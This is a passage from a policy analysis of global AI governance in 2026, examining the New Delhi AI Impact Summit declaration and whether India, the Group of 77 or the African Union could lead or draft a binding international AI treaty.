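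Companies announced more than $200 billion in investment at the summit, including $110 billion over seven years from the Indian conglomerate Reliance. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, contrasts these sums with the lack of binding commitments. If the companies follow through, India will gain a great deal of compute, but the announcements do not entitle any other developing country to use it.

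### Safety discussions and critics

People at the summit discussed safety, although the declaration avoids the word. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, presented the International AI Safety Report, which reviews evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. The report covers dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises specific safeguards if its model reaches a specified capability. In March, members of the UN's scientific panel elected Bengio as one of their two co-chairs, so the same evidence can reach the UN without going through the summit.

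Other sessions dealt with how to test models that already get near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks, according to Brookings. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* describes an official session on monitoring the effects of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, found more interest in cooperation and shared tools than she had expected, which she thought was almost a return to the Bletchley discussions. Governments made no commitment on frontier AI as a result of any of this.

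Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, dismissed the summit's declaration as more generic voluntary promises. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticized the declaration for having no enforceable safety standards and no mechanisms against bias, misuse of surveillance or job losses. But the article also noted that earlier summits had not been designed to produce binding standards, so New Delhi was not unusual in this respect.

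CPPR complained that heads of state and technology executives had prominent forums, while labour leaders and human-rights groups had no equivalent. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) argue in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* that developing countries were once again offering their land, resources and populations to help companies expand AI. They see this especially in Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on technology supply chains that India joined at the summit. Their objection is a version of the worry that subsidised access deepens dependence.

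### Did it set a treaty agenda?

Singh and colleagues argue that India proved a developing country could set the terms of a major technology summit and win broad agreement. They are right about the summit's subject matter. India made access and everyday use the central topics, and governments that had disagreed in Paris signed the result.

The declaration contains no mandate to negotiate a treaty and no instruction to prepare one. It sets no deadlines and creates no body to review progress. The closest thing to such a body is India's secretariat for the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary project with about a quarter as many endorsers as the declaration. The participants "look forward to continued cooperation" but assign no task to the next summit. Guterres's call for a global framework came from the UN, nine months after the summit.

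The link to UN talks is also weak. DFRLab called it striking that the declaration mentions neither the UN's scientific panel nor its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to meet in Geneva that July. The South Centre brief nevertheless describes the summit as clearly linked to both. UN officials held a consultation on the Dialogue alongside the summit, and many representatives of developing countries took part. So the summit helped these countries prepare for the UN talks.

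The South Centre brief proposed in May that the Dialogue take up the declaration's priorities, including the democratisation of AI resources. The Dialogue's co-chairs, Estonia and El Salvador, had already suggested access and capacity-building as themes. That overlap is poor evidence of India's influence, because the General Assembly had put capacity-building on the Dialogue's agenda in August 2025, six months before the summit. A UN resolution containing a distinctive phrase such as "democratic diffusion" would be better evidence. Three months after the summit, using its language at the UN was still only a proposal.

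### Preparing binding law or replacing it

Voluntary agreements can prepare the way for treaties by letting governments find out what others will accept before anyone takes on a legal duty. In 1963, for example, the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles for outer space, and states wrote most of them into the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. On AI, *The Big Picture*, an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, argues that non-binding frameworks made it easier for a wide range of countries to help shape norms.

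But the 1963 declaration already included rules that no state could claim territory in space and that states were responsible for their national activities there. Treaty drafters could copy these almost word for word. The New Delhi declaration has no comparable rule on who must share compute, pay for training or test a model. The projects attached to it are more useful to a drafter. For example, a test method from the Trusted AI Commons could become a technical annex to a treaty if enough countries used it first.

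Voluntary agreements can also take the place of law, because a government under pressure to act can point to a declaration it has signed, and a company can point to its pledges. The opt-in design that CPPR credits with bringing in nearly 100 countries also lets each of them avoid commitments it would find burdensome. For the United States, the declaration looks more like a substitute for law than a step toward it, since the US delegation rejected global governance at the same summit where it endorsed the text.

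Governments can also easily redirect voluntary institutions. Britain's AI Safety Institute, a product of the Bletchley summit, became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the United States renamed its own safety institute and changed its focus four months later. Neither government broke a legal duty, and India could change or close the Trusted AI Commons secretariat just as freely.

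Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Singh and colleagues suggest that the summit start discussions on an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, which would audit AI models and give developing countries access to evaluation tools. CERN was founded by a treaty. To give an AI institution the same legal basis, governments would first have to agree to negotiate a treaty, which they did not do in New Delhi.

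## Does India want a binding AI treaty, and could it lead one?

Press reports of India's main UN statements on AI in 2026 contain no call for a binding treaty. Its ministers asked that developing countries have more capacity and influence, and defended every country's freedom to build its own AI. But India has founded a treaty organisation before, and its government now says the country needs an AI law, so its position on international rules could change.

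### What India asks for at the UN

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, gave India an obvious chance to propose binding rules. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told the meeting that AI governance must rest on "preserving human oversight, upholding human rights, and preventing its misuse", according to ANI's *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026). A treaty could cover all three, but he presented them only as principles. He also called the Dialogue a "deciding forum", although it cannot adopt binding rules.

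The minister said that for developing countries to take a meaningful part in AI governance, "we must first close the glaring capacity gaps that exist today". Taken literally, this means aid would have to come before rules, and closing the gaps would take years. It could also be an opening position, in which India would support rules that other countries want in return for help building capacity. He did not say which rules India might support. He praised India's domestic guidelines for promoting growth without stifling innovation, as IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) also reported.

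India's reported positions at a September meeting in New York do not require a new AI treaty. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, chaired the meeting of what India calls like-minded Global South countries and their friends. He said AI must remain "human-centric" and that members should share the tools and frameworks they had developed, according to Prokerala's *EAM Jaishankar calls for strengthening Global South solidarity to face crises* (2026). Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) reported that he also warned that AI must not create new divides, and that India urged the countries to raise their concerns through existing platforms.

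Jaishankar was more critical of international organisations than his junior minister had been in Geneva. He said they had "become a problem for us to solve", according to The New Indian Express' *‘Global South in front row of global crisis, back row of decision-making’* (2026). India wants AI talks held at the UN, but it also wants to reform the UN and has long sought a permanent seat on the Security Council.

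Jaishankar stated India's position most clearly in his speech to the General Assembly on 26 September. He defended "the right of each nation, to shape its eco-system" through its own models and its own decisions on how to use them (webindia123, *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA*, 2026). Four days earlier, in the same debate, Türkiye's president had called for a UN convention on AI (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). India could have supported that idea with little downside, but Jaishankar talked about national choice.

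A right to build national models would help justify the access agenda, because few countries can exercise that right without outside compute. But it would make frontier-risk rules harder to write. A treaty that required outside inspectors to test models before release, or limited what models could do, would restrict the choice that Jaishankar defended. Drafters could limit such rules to models more capable than any India has built, but India might still object because the rules would apply to its developers once they caught up.

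Jaishankar came closest to discussing international law on AI at a session on maritime security. He said the UN Charter and the law of the sea remained essential frameworks for how states behave, and called for transparency, confidence-building and technical cooperation, according to IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026). So he was applying existing law to AI and adding voluntary measures. India does not oppose treaties in general. In his June *Keynote address by EAM Dr. S Jaishankar at the Jeju Forum* (2026), Jaishankar said countries must collectively protect international law and gave the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as a good example.

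Prime Minister Narendra Modi had been slightly more specific at the New Delhi summit. He called for an international framework for data that countries can trust, for safety rules that anyone can see (a "glass box"), and for AI that reflects human values, according to PMIndia's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session* (2026). The data framework could become a treaty chapter and the safety rules a duty on developers, but the summit's declaration did not take either step.

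### Domestic guidelines and a possible AI law

India's IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. Their seven principles include "Innovation over Restraint". A committee developed the principles from a report by India's central bank, according to JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025). AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) describes the guidelines as combining voluntary measures with "techno-legal" instruments. These build rules into the technology itself, for example by having an image generator mark its output as artificial.

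The guidelines did not recommend a binding AI law. The government said India did not need a law covering all sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). But it was willing to impose binding rules on deepfakes. Since February 2026, platforms such as X and Instagram have had three hours to remove AI-generated content once a court or competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

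The government became more open to a wider AI law during 2026. In July the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, said the time had probably come to consider separate legislation. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on AI safety and deepfakes (IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026)). Two weeks later he said that AI's risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026)).

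On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the paper's delay on developments in advanced models. The ministry may be rethinking the paper to deal with frontier AI, or it may simply have missed its deadline.

Governments like to negotiate international rules that resemble their own. The European Union could use its AI Act as a model in treaty talks, but India has no equivalent and has not decided how far to bind its own companies. After President Trump and leading technology firms signed a voluntary safety accord in September, Indian industry experts urged India to write its own framework but disagreed on whether voluntary measures would be enough, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026).

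### The International Solar Alliance

The best evidence that India can create a treaty organisation is the International Solar Alliance, which it launched with France at the Paris climate conference in 2015. The founding agreement opened for signature in November 2016 and entered into force in December 2017, after fifteen countries had ratified it. More than 100 countries have since signed. The secretariat is in Gurugram, near Delhi, and India promised about $27 million to support it for its first five years.

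The alliance grew quickly partly because it requires little of its members. It helps countries pool their demand for solar equipment, train technicians and find finance, but members choose which programmes to join and whether to contribute money. The founders wanted to mobilise more than $1 trillion of investment by 2030, but the agreement does not oblige any member to provide it. Members can also leave easily. The United States joined in 2021, and in January 2026 Trump ordered its withdrawal from the alliance and dozens of other international organisations.

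India could use the same design for AI. A founding agreement could set up a secretariat in India and programmes for shared compute, training and testing tools, and governments could join without having to contribute money or limit their own models. Prokerala reported that Jaishankar has presented the Solar Alliance as an alternative to relying on the Global North, though he was speaking about climate. Such an organisation would suit India's stated views on AI and give poorer countries a permanent place to ask for help, but it would not give them a legal right to receive it.

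### The Covid-19 patent waiver

India tried to win a stronger entitlement during the pandemic. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend intellectual-property rules for Covid-19 products, so that manufacturers in poorer countries could make them without exposing their governments to trade sanctions. More than 100 countries eventually supported the proposal. In May 2021 the United States backed a waiver for vaccines, but the European Union, Britain and Switzerland remained opposed.

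WTO decisions normally need consensus, so opponents could block the proposal without winning a vote. India, South Africa, the United States and the European Union negotiated a compromise, and the full membership adopted a revised version of it in June 2022, twenty months after the original proposal.

| | Proposal of October 2020 | Decision of June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights affected | Patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets | Patents, chiefly a limit on exports |
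| Products | Vaccines, medicines, tests and equipment | Vaccines and what is needed to make them |
| Countries | All WTO members | Developing-country members |
| Duration | Until most people in the world had immunity | Five years, with a possible extension |

Even the part on patents changed less than it seems, because governments could already license a local manufacturer to make a patented product without the patent holder's consent. The decision mainly let them export more of the vaccines made under these licenses. Members gave themselves six months to decide whether to include tests and treatments, missed the deadline, and still had no agreement in early 2024.

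India and South Africa set the agenda by writing the first text, gathering a large coalition and persuading the United States to change its position on vaccines. They then lost control of the wording to governments whose companies owned the technology. The omission of trade secrets from the 2022 decision is particularly relevant to AI, because a treaty modelled on that decision would not cover the most valuable know-how of leading AI companies. A patent describes an invention publicly, but these companies keep that know-how secret, including the weights of their closed models and the details of their training methods.

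### Votes on autonomous weapons

India sought to avoid new obligations when the UN took up autonomous weapons. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on them by 152 votes to 4. India voted against it, along with Russia, Belarus and Mali, even though it banned nothing and mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. A year later India abstained when 166 countries voted to hold consultations in New York.

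India argued that autonomous weapons should be discussed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and that a binding instrument was premature. Because the convention works by consensus, keeping the talks there also let India block a treaty.

These votes suggest that India resists binding limits on technology it expects to need, which could include frontier models. They do not prove that it would oppose a treaty on civilian AI. India has military reasons to keep its options open, because it has disputed borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, but an AI treaty would probably exclude defence, as the Council of Europe's does. The votes also put India at odds with most developing countries, which voted for both resolutions.

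Indian diplomats have nevertheless done useful drafting work on the same subject. Amandeep Singh Gill, now the UN's technology envoy, chaired the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018 as India's ambassador. Under him, the participants agreed on possible guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. A year later they adopted a slightly longer version. The principles were not binding, but Gill got military powers and supporters of a ban to accept the same text.

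### Alignments and ambitions

India depends on the United States for much of the technology it needs. It also belongs to the US-led Pax Silica alliance, which aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure and to reduce dependence on China. India can still propose an AI treaty as a member, but a text that obliged American companies to share compute or know-how would bring it into conflict with the US government, which controls exports of the chips that Indian data centres use.

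India's rivalry with China could make it harder for India to lead a treaty. Their soldiers fought on the disputed border in 2020, after which India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. Relations have improved since the two governments agreed on border patrols in 2024, and India chaired the BRICS group, which includes China, in 2026. But India has stayed out of China's new AI organisation and would probably not want to draft a treaty that gave it a central role. China, in turn, has little reason to let a rival take credit for speaking for developing countries.

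Jaishankar rejects the idea that India must choose a side. "The world will not be defined by binary choices," he wrote in September, according to Prokerala's *Global South's voice will continue to matter amidst geopolitical fragmentation, conflicts* (2026). This stance could help a drafter who needs to talk to both the United States and China. It also gives India a reason to avoid clauses that would anger either country, and those on compute and frontier AI would be the most likely to.

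India also wants to be an AI power. The New Delhi summit showed India's ambition to be a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. In November, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask defence and aerospace organisations to prioritise Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. Government programmes are supporting 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates in AI, according to the government's press service, PIB.

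If this succeeds, India's interests will move away from those of poorer countries. Countries that only import AI gain from strict duties to share it, but an exporter may have to carry out those duties, and India's own companies could be required to license technology at cost or pay a levy. India might then prefer to offer its tools voluntarily, as Jaishankar suggested in New York, and choose which countries receive them.

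### Would other countries accept India as lead drafter?

India has some claim to other developing countries' trust. As chair of the G20 group of large economies in 2023, it secured permanent membership for the African Union. In January of that year, 125 countries took part in India's online summit for the Global South. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres congratulated India on its leadership in organising the New Delhi summit. In October 2025 Jaishankar said that several countries looked to India for inspiration on AI, according to The Tribune's *India bears a special responsibility* (2025).

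India makes that last claim for itself. Other governments attend its meetings but have not asked it to negotiate for them, and fewer than a third of the Group of 77 endorsed the New Delhi declaration. In the September debate, South Africa's foreign minister said that Africa must have a stake in shaping AI rules, Jahangir and Hendrix reported. Malaysia's foreign minister complained that the Global South could not simply become a destination for data centres while others made the decisions, according to Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). India is actively seeking investment in data centres, so it might not prioritise Malaysia's concerns about the water, energy and land they use when drafting a treaty. Pakistan, also a member of the Group of 77, would be unlikely to accept India as its spokesman.

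India's conduct during the pandemic also hurt its standing. It sent more than 60 million vaccine doses abroad by the spring of 2021, but largely stopped exports when infections surged at home. African countries that relied on the COVAX vaccine-sharing scheme did not get the doses they expected. Most governments would have put their own citizens first, but a poor country might reasonably ask for binding supply commitments from India as well as from the United States.

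At the WTO's 2024 ministerial conference, India and South Africa also kept an investment agreement out of the organisation's rules. More than 120 members, most of them developing countries, supported the agreement. India objected that a group of members should not be able to add an agreement to the WTO without everyone's consent. India has defended consensus in other forums too, but here it put that principle above what many poorer countries said they wanted.

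A more practical problem is India's shortage of diplomats. An Indian parliamentary committee counted 1,011 officers in the main diplomatic cadre in 2023 and said the service was perhaps the most short-staffed compared with those of many smaller economies. These officers cover every subject and more than 100 countries. Even so, a small, well-prepared team can produce a text. At the 2023 G20 summit, Indian negotiators secured a joint declaration despite the dispute over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Their leader, Amitabh Kant, said this took more than 200 hours of talks and 15 drafts. Treaty talks would last far longer, but few other developing countries could match India's staff or its new AI Safety Institute.

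India's record on benefit-sharing is more consistent than its record on limits. According to an IANS headline, India called for fair sharing of pathogens and the benefits from them under the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, a treaty adopted in 2025, in the same week as Jaishankar's speech. India is willing to argue for legal commitments on that subject, and it could plausibly do the same for compute or training. Other governments have much less reason to trust it to draft a treaty on frontier risks.

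India would be more acceptable as a leader if it had a partner. India founded the Solar Alliance with France and proposed the patent waiver with South Africa, and in September 2026 it joined Kenya, Brazil, Barbados and the European Union in a declaration on multilateralism (Jahangir and Hendrix). An African co-drafter could win support from countries that India does not speak for, and could object if India protected its own developers at their expense. India's next scheduled chance to propose a jointly drafted text at the UN is the second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

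## Could the Group of 77 or the African Union produce a common treaty text?

A treaty draft from India, even with an African co-author, would need the support of a large bloc at the UN. The Group of 77 has enough votes to open negotiations, and the African Union has more experience writing treaties. Neither called for a global AI treaty in its main AI statements of spring and summer 2026.

### How the Group of 77 agrees on a position

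The Group of 77 has 134 members and a new chair every January. The post rotates by region, and the chair country acts as the group's coordinator and spokesperson, according to Prensa Latina's *Uruguay assumes G77+China presidency* (2026). Iraq chaired in 2025 and Uruguay in 2026. The group's permanent office in New York is small, so diplomats from the chair's mission do much of the work and hand it over after a year. Treaty talks often last several years, so the group could have three or four lead negotiators during a single negotiation.

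The Group of 77 decides by consensus, so a paragraph stays open until no member objects to it. In September 2025 the Maldives wanted stronger language on debt relief. A Maldivian official, Naeem (2026), explained in *37th Annual Meeting of Senior Officials of the Group of 77* that nearly half the members were at risk of debt distress, but the group had not had enough time to work out a position. The Maldives accepted the weaker text. It also dissociated itself from two paragraphs on the Chagos Archipelago, which let the other members keep them.

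Dissociation works for declarations because nobody has to carry them out, whereas a treaty party has to carry out every article unless the treaty allows exceptions. If the group could not agree on strong wording about debt, which has troubled its members for decades, it would probably find it harder to agree on compute quotas.

Consensus also preserves old wording. The G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) opens with almost the same paragraphs as the previous year's. It changes "eighty years ago" to "eighty-one years ago" and again calls the meeting an occasion "to chart a new course". A phrase on AI that gets into one declaration is therefore likely to reappear in the next, so the member that proposes it first has an advantage.

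China is on the Group of 77's membership list but describes itself as a supporter, not a member, hence the name "the Group of 77 and China". Its ambiguous status matters more for AI than for most subjects because China is one of the two major AI states. In 2025 the group's ministers asked "in particular developed countries" to invest more in AI capacity-building. A treaty clause to that effect would oblige the United States and Europe to pay but not China, which UN climate agreements class as a developing country. The US Senate would be very unlikely to approve such a treaty, and the group could hardly name China as a contributor without China's consent.

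### How the African Union agrees on a position

The African Union starts the drafting process with experts. Its Commission, the permanent staff in Addis Ababa, coordinated the drafting of the Continental AI Strategy with a working group on AI, Africa's regional economic communities and several UN agencies. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, provided technical and financial support, according to the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024).

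Ministers responsible for the subject normally review a draft African Union treaty before it goes to the Executive Council, which consists mostly of foreign ministers. Heads of state adopt the most important texts, including treaties, at a summit. If they cannot reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds majority, so one government cannot hold up a text indefinitely.

Agreeing on a common text can be quick when the text is not binding. According to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the version that experts were asked to validate dates from May 2024, and the Executive Council endorsed the strategy in Accra on 18 and 19 July.

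At the UN, African diplomats negotiate through the African Group, which has 54 members and meets in both New York and Geneva. Its chair in New York changes every month, so the group relies on a lead country for long negotiations, as it relied on Nigeria in the tax negotiations. If the African Union has already adopted a common position, the lead country has something close to instructions. Otherwise the diplomats have to settle their differences during the talks.

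Ghana used this route in 2026 for a resolution on the enslavement of Africans. African leaders adopted a decision by consensus in February. MyJoyOnline (2026) reported that Ghana was to begin seeking support from the Group of 77 and the Caribbean Community in New York on 20 February, and that consultations on the text were due to run from 23 February to 12 March. A proposal for AI treaty talks could follow the same route, but it would take longer than three weeks because governments would also have to agree on a forum, a deadline and a budget.

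### Votes at the UN

The Group of 77 has 133 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, including China's and those of all 54 African states. Palestine also belongs to the group but has no vote.

The Assembly can usually open treaty talks by a simple majority of the countries voting yes or no, since abstentions do not count. Opponents can ask it to classify the matter as an "important question", which would raise the threshold to two thirds. Treaty law also sets two thirds as the default for adopting a text at an international conference, but negotiators can choose another rule, and many choose consensus. The table assumes that all 193 countries vote yes or no.

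| Step | Votes needed | Group of 77 and China (133) | African Group (54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open talks by simple majority | 97 | 36 to spare | 43 short |
| Adopt a text by two thirds | 129 | 4 to spare | 75 short |
| Bind a particular state | That state's own consent | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Many countries abstain or stay away, which lowers the number of votes needed to pass a text. When a committee approved Russia's AI draft by 79 votes to 57 in November 2026, 69 votes would have been enough. Under a two-thirds rule, the draft would have needed 91 votes and failed.

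In December 2019 a similar vote in the Assembly, also on a Russian proposal, opened talks on a cybercrime convention by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. The United States and the European Union's members voted against it but took part in the negotiations and won changes to the text. Five years later the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote. So the Group of 77 could open AI talks with the votes of a little over half its members if enough other countries abstained.

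The African Group cannot win a vote alone. However, its 54 members can deny a text a two-thirds majority if they all vote against it and at least 32 other countries abstain or stay away.

Countries that lose a vote can also ignore the result. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and it took effect in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it, so it does not bind them. The United States and China could likewise stay out of an AI treaty, even if China voted for the text. The Group of 77 can therefore use its majority to start a negotiation, and possibly to produce a finished text, but not to obtain compute.

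### What the Group of 77 has produced on AI

The Group of 77 was slow to take up AI. Its leaders held a summit on science, technology and innovation in Havana in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, but their declaration did not mention AI, according to Digital Watch's *Havana declaration*. The leaders' declaration also omitted digital public infrastructure, such as state-backed identity and payment systems, which India had just promoted at the G20. Digital Watch suggested that diplomats may have run out of time or that China may have objected.

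Two years later, the G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2025) called for long-term financial support for AI capacity-building and a meaningful role for developing countries in setting norms, with the UN at the centre. It was more specific about data, calling for a global framework that would "distribute the monetary and non-monetary benefits of data with developing countries". This is the group's clearest demand for benefit-sharing, and its wording resembles that of treaties on genetic resources. A drafter would still have to decide which uses of data require payment and who must pay.

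The ministers also welcomed the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building, which China drafted and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. The resolution encourages countries to help developing countries but does not require them to. China and Zambia have since set up a separate Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China's UN ambassador addressed in May 2026 (Fu, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). If the Group of 77 rejected a Chinese proposal, China could take it to the Group of Friends instead.

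The August 2025 resolution that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue has had more practical effect. Spain and Costa Rica, a member of the Group of 77, led the negotiations together, and the General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus. The group had pressed for regional diversity on the panel, and acknowledged Guterres's efforts to provide it.

A common statement by the Group of 77 does not commit any member's vote. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, Uruguay spoke for the group in favour of the nominees and regretted that a vote had been called. Paraguay, also a member, then voted against the nominees with the United States.

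Uruguay also referred in that speech to an "urgent need for comprehensive international frameworks" on AI, according to the G77's February *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). Treaty supporters could quote the phrase, but Uruguay did not say the frameworks should be binding, and it listed national sovereignty first among the principles they should uphold.

The group's position was fuller by July, when the first Global Dialogue brought more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries to Geneva. Uruguay called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and set out four priorities in the G77's July *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026):

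- permanent capacity-building that reaches universities, regulators and public administrations as well as individual trainees
- "innovative voluntary financing options"
- a Dialogue that arranges partnerships and technical help
- closer coordination among UN bodies

The second priority is a weak opening bid because the group asked for voluntary money before any donor had refused a binding contribution. A negotiator who wanted assessed payments would first have to persuade the group to ask for them. Uruguay also said that governments had built the architecture for AI governance and that "the next challenge is implementation". Governments that believe this have less reason to spend years negotiating a treaty.

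The statement supported safe AI and human oversight but proposed no specific rules for frontier AI. Guterres had asked the same meeting for progress on safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, an environmental and development institute. The group's response was mostly about capacity. In May, Uruguay had insisted in the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) that talks on every theme keep "a clear and explicit development orientation". The group would therefore be more likely to accept frontier-risk rules if their sponsors tied them to development.

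Uruguay also had to leave some of its own views out of the group's July statement. That statement does not mention human rights, whereas Uruguay's national statement called for AI grounded in international human rights law, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Uruguay had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights ten months earlier. The paper concludes that human rights divided governments, and that universal access to AI was the only recurring theme that could lead to some commitments.

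### The next text from the Global Dialogue

The co-chairs of the first Dialogue, El Salvador and Estonia, ended it with a summary that governments did not have to approve. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs found emerging agreement that poorer countries need capacity as well as access. But they also noted that views differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which could include disagreement about whether to have a treaty at all.

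The second Global Dialogue on AI involves a harder drafting task. Its co-chairs, Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations so that governments can "agree on common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The result will feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital technology.

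These understandings will not be binding either, but governments will have to agree on their wording. Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Group of 77 member with about 50,000 people, will share control of the drafts as a co-chair. It cannot write in the group's demands without losing the other side's trust, but it can put a sentence about access to compute in the first version. If that sentence stayed in the agreed text, the group could quote it in a later proposal for treaty talks.

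### African strategies, declarations and money

According to Okolo and Raji, the Continental AI Strategy deals with four kinds of risk. Environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres' water use. System-level risks include bias and the misuse of personal data, and structural risks include unemployment and unequal access to AI. The fourth kind is risk to African values, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge. The list reflects harms that African governments already face or expect soon, but it has no separate category for severe harm from frontier AI.

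Most African governments would also enter treaty talks without a national AI policy. Okolo and Raji counted 13 countries with an AI strategy or draft policy in July 2025.

In April 2025, delegates at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. They agreed to support national policies in line with the continental strategy and proposed a platform for sharing knowledge, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration*. They also proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, with money to come from governments, companies and philanthropists.

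That is roughly a hundred times the African Union's annual budget, so nearly all of it would have to come from elsewhere. A year after Kigali, the African Union's Peace and Security Council, which has 15 member states, was still asking the Commission to "expedite the establishment of an African Fund for AI". Its *Communiqué* (2026) gives no sum and names no contributor. In November 2025, the United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa, but through its own aid programme rather than an African fund.

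In the same communiqué, the Council asked the Commission to speed up work on the unfinished "Common African Position" on AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development. The Council had already taken decisions on AI in 2024 and 2025.

Its demands went further than those of the Group of 77. It wanted digital industrial policies that support technology transfer, data storage within Africa and disclosure of source code, the human-readable instructions behind software. AI companies would fiercely resist disclosing their source code. Disclosure would also leave out much of what matters in large AI models, because source code does not include a model's weights.

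The Council also advocated the gradual development of "AI governance and regulatory frameworks/charter". Several African Union treaties are called charters, so this could be a step towards binding law, though the wording leaves the legal form open. An African charter would bind only the African states that ratified it, but it could still serve as a draft for a wider treaty because 54 governments would already have argued over its text.

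### The Malabo Convention

Africa's experience with an earlier technology treaty is discouraging. Heads of state adopted the African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. It requires parties to protect personal data, regulate electronic commerce and criminalise various computer offences. The convention needed ratification by only 15 states, just over a quarter of the membership, but did not reach that number until May 2023 and entered into force the following month.

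Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya, four of the continent's largest digital economies, were not among the first 15 parties. Many governments had meanwhile passed their own data-protection laws, often modelled on European ones, and had less need of the convention. African leaders adopted the text before OpenAI was founded, and it entered into force after the release of ChatGPT. An AI treaty that took nine years to enter into force would probably contain outdated definitions and technical thresholds.

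African governments can move much faster when their leaders care about the result. They signed the agreement creating the African Continental Free Trade Area in March 2018, and it took effect 14 months later with 22 ratifications. That agreement promised access to markets, while the Malabo Convention mostly required governments to write laws and fund agencies, with little money to help. This suggests that African governments would ratify an AI treaty sooner if it gave its parties funding or compute than if it imposed only safety duties. The comparison doesn't show whether the countries that would have to provide the funding or compute would ratify it.

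### Divisions within the two blocs

The Group of 77 includes some of the world's poorest countries and some of the largest buyers of AI chips. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are building data centres that most members could not afford, and they would become donors under a treaty that required every rich state to contribute. The poorest members already speak separately on some matters. Two days after the group issued its 2025 declaration, ministers of the Least Developed Countries (2025) issued their own.

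Foreign policy divides the members too. BRICS foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement in May 2026 because of differences over the Iran war, according to *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026). Most BRICS countries, including Iran and the United Arab Emirates, also belong to the Group of 77. Even if an AI text didn't mention the war, a clause on sanctions or chip export controls would raise some of the same disputes. Governments that buy American chips under licence would not want to condemn the licensing system.

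Several outside partners want to work with African governments on AI governance. Some of these governments have joined WAICO, while ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* proposes a joint framework that would combine the continental strategy with the European Union's regulatory experience. Partners can also influence a text by paying for the experts who draft it. UNESCO's support for the strategy was fairly uncontroversial, but Chinese or European support for a treaty draft would make other governments suspicious.

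African officials also disagree about what Africa should try to build. The Peace and Security Council wants African sovereignty over "the entire AI ecosystem". Gabon's digital minister, Marc-Alexandre Doumba, told the Global Dialogue that low- and middle-income economies could not aspire to develop AI as the big economies do, and needed to do it differently (United Nations, *AI opportunities and implications*). A treaty based on his view would fund small models, local data and cheap energy, while one based on the Council's view would need chips, source code and much more money. Until African governments choose, their negotiators are likely to ask for all of these, and donors can then pick whatever costs them least.

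### Who should open the talks, and who should write?

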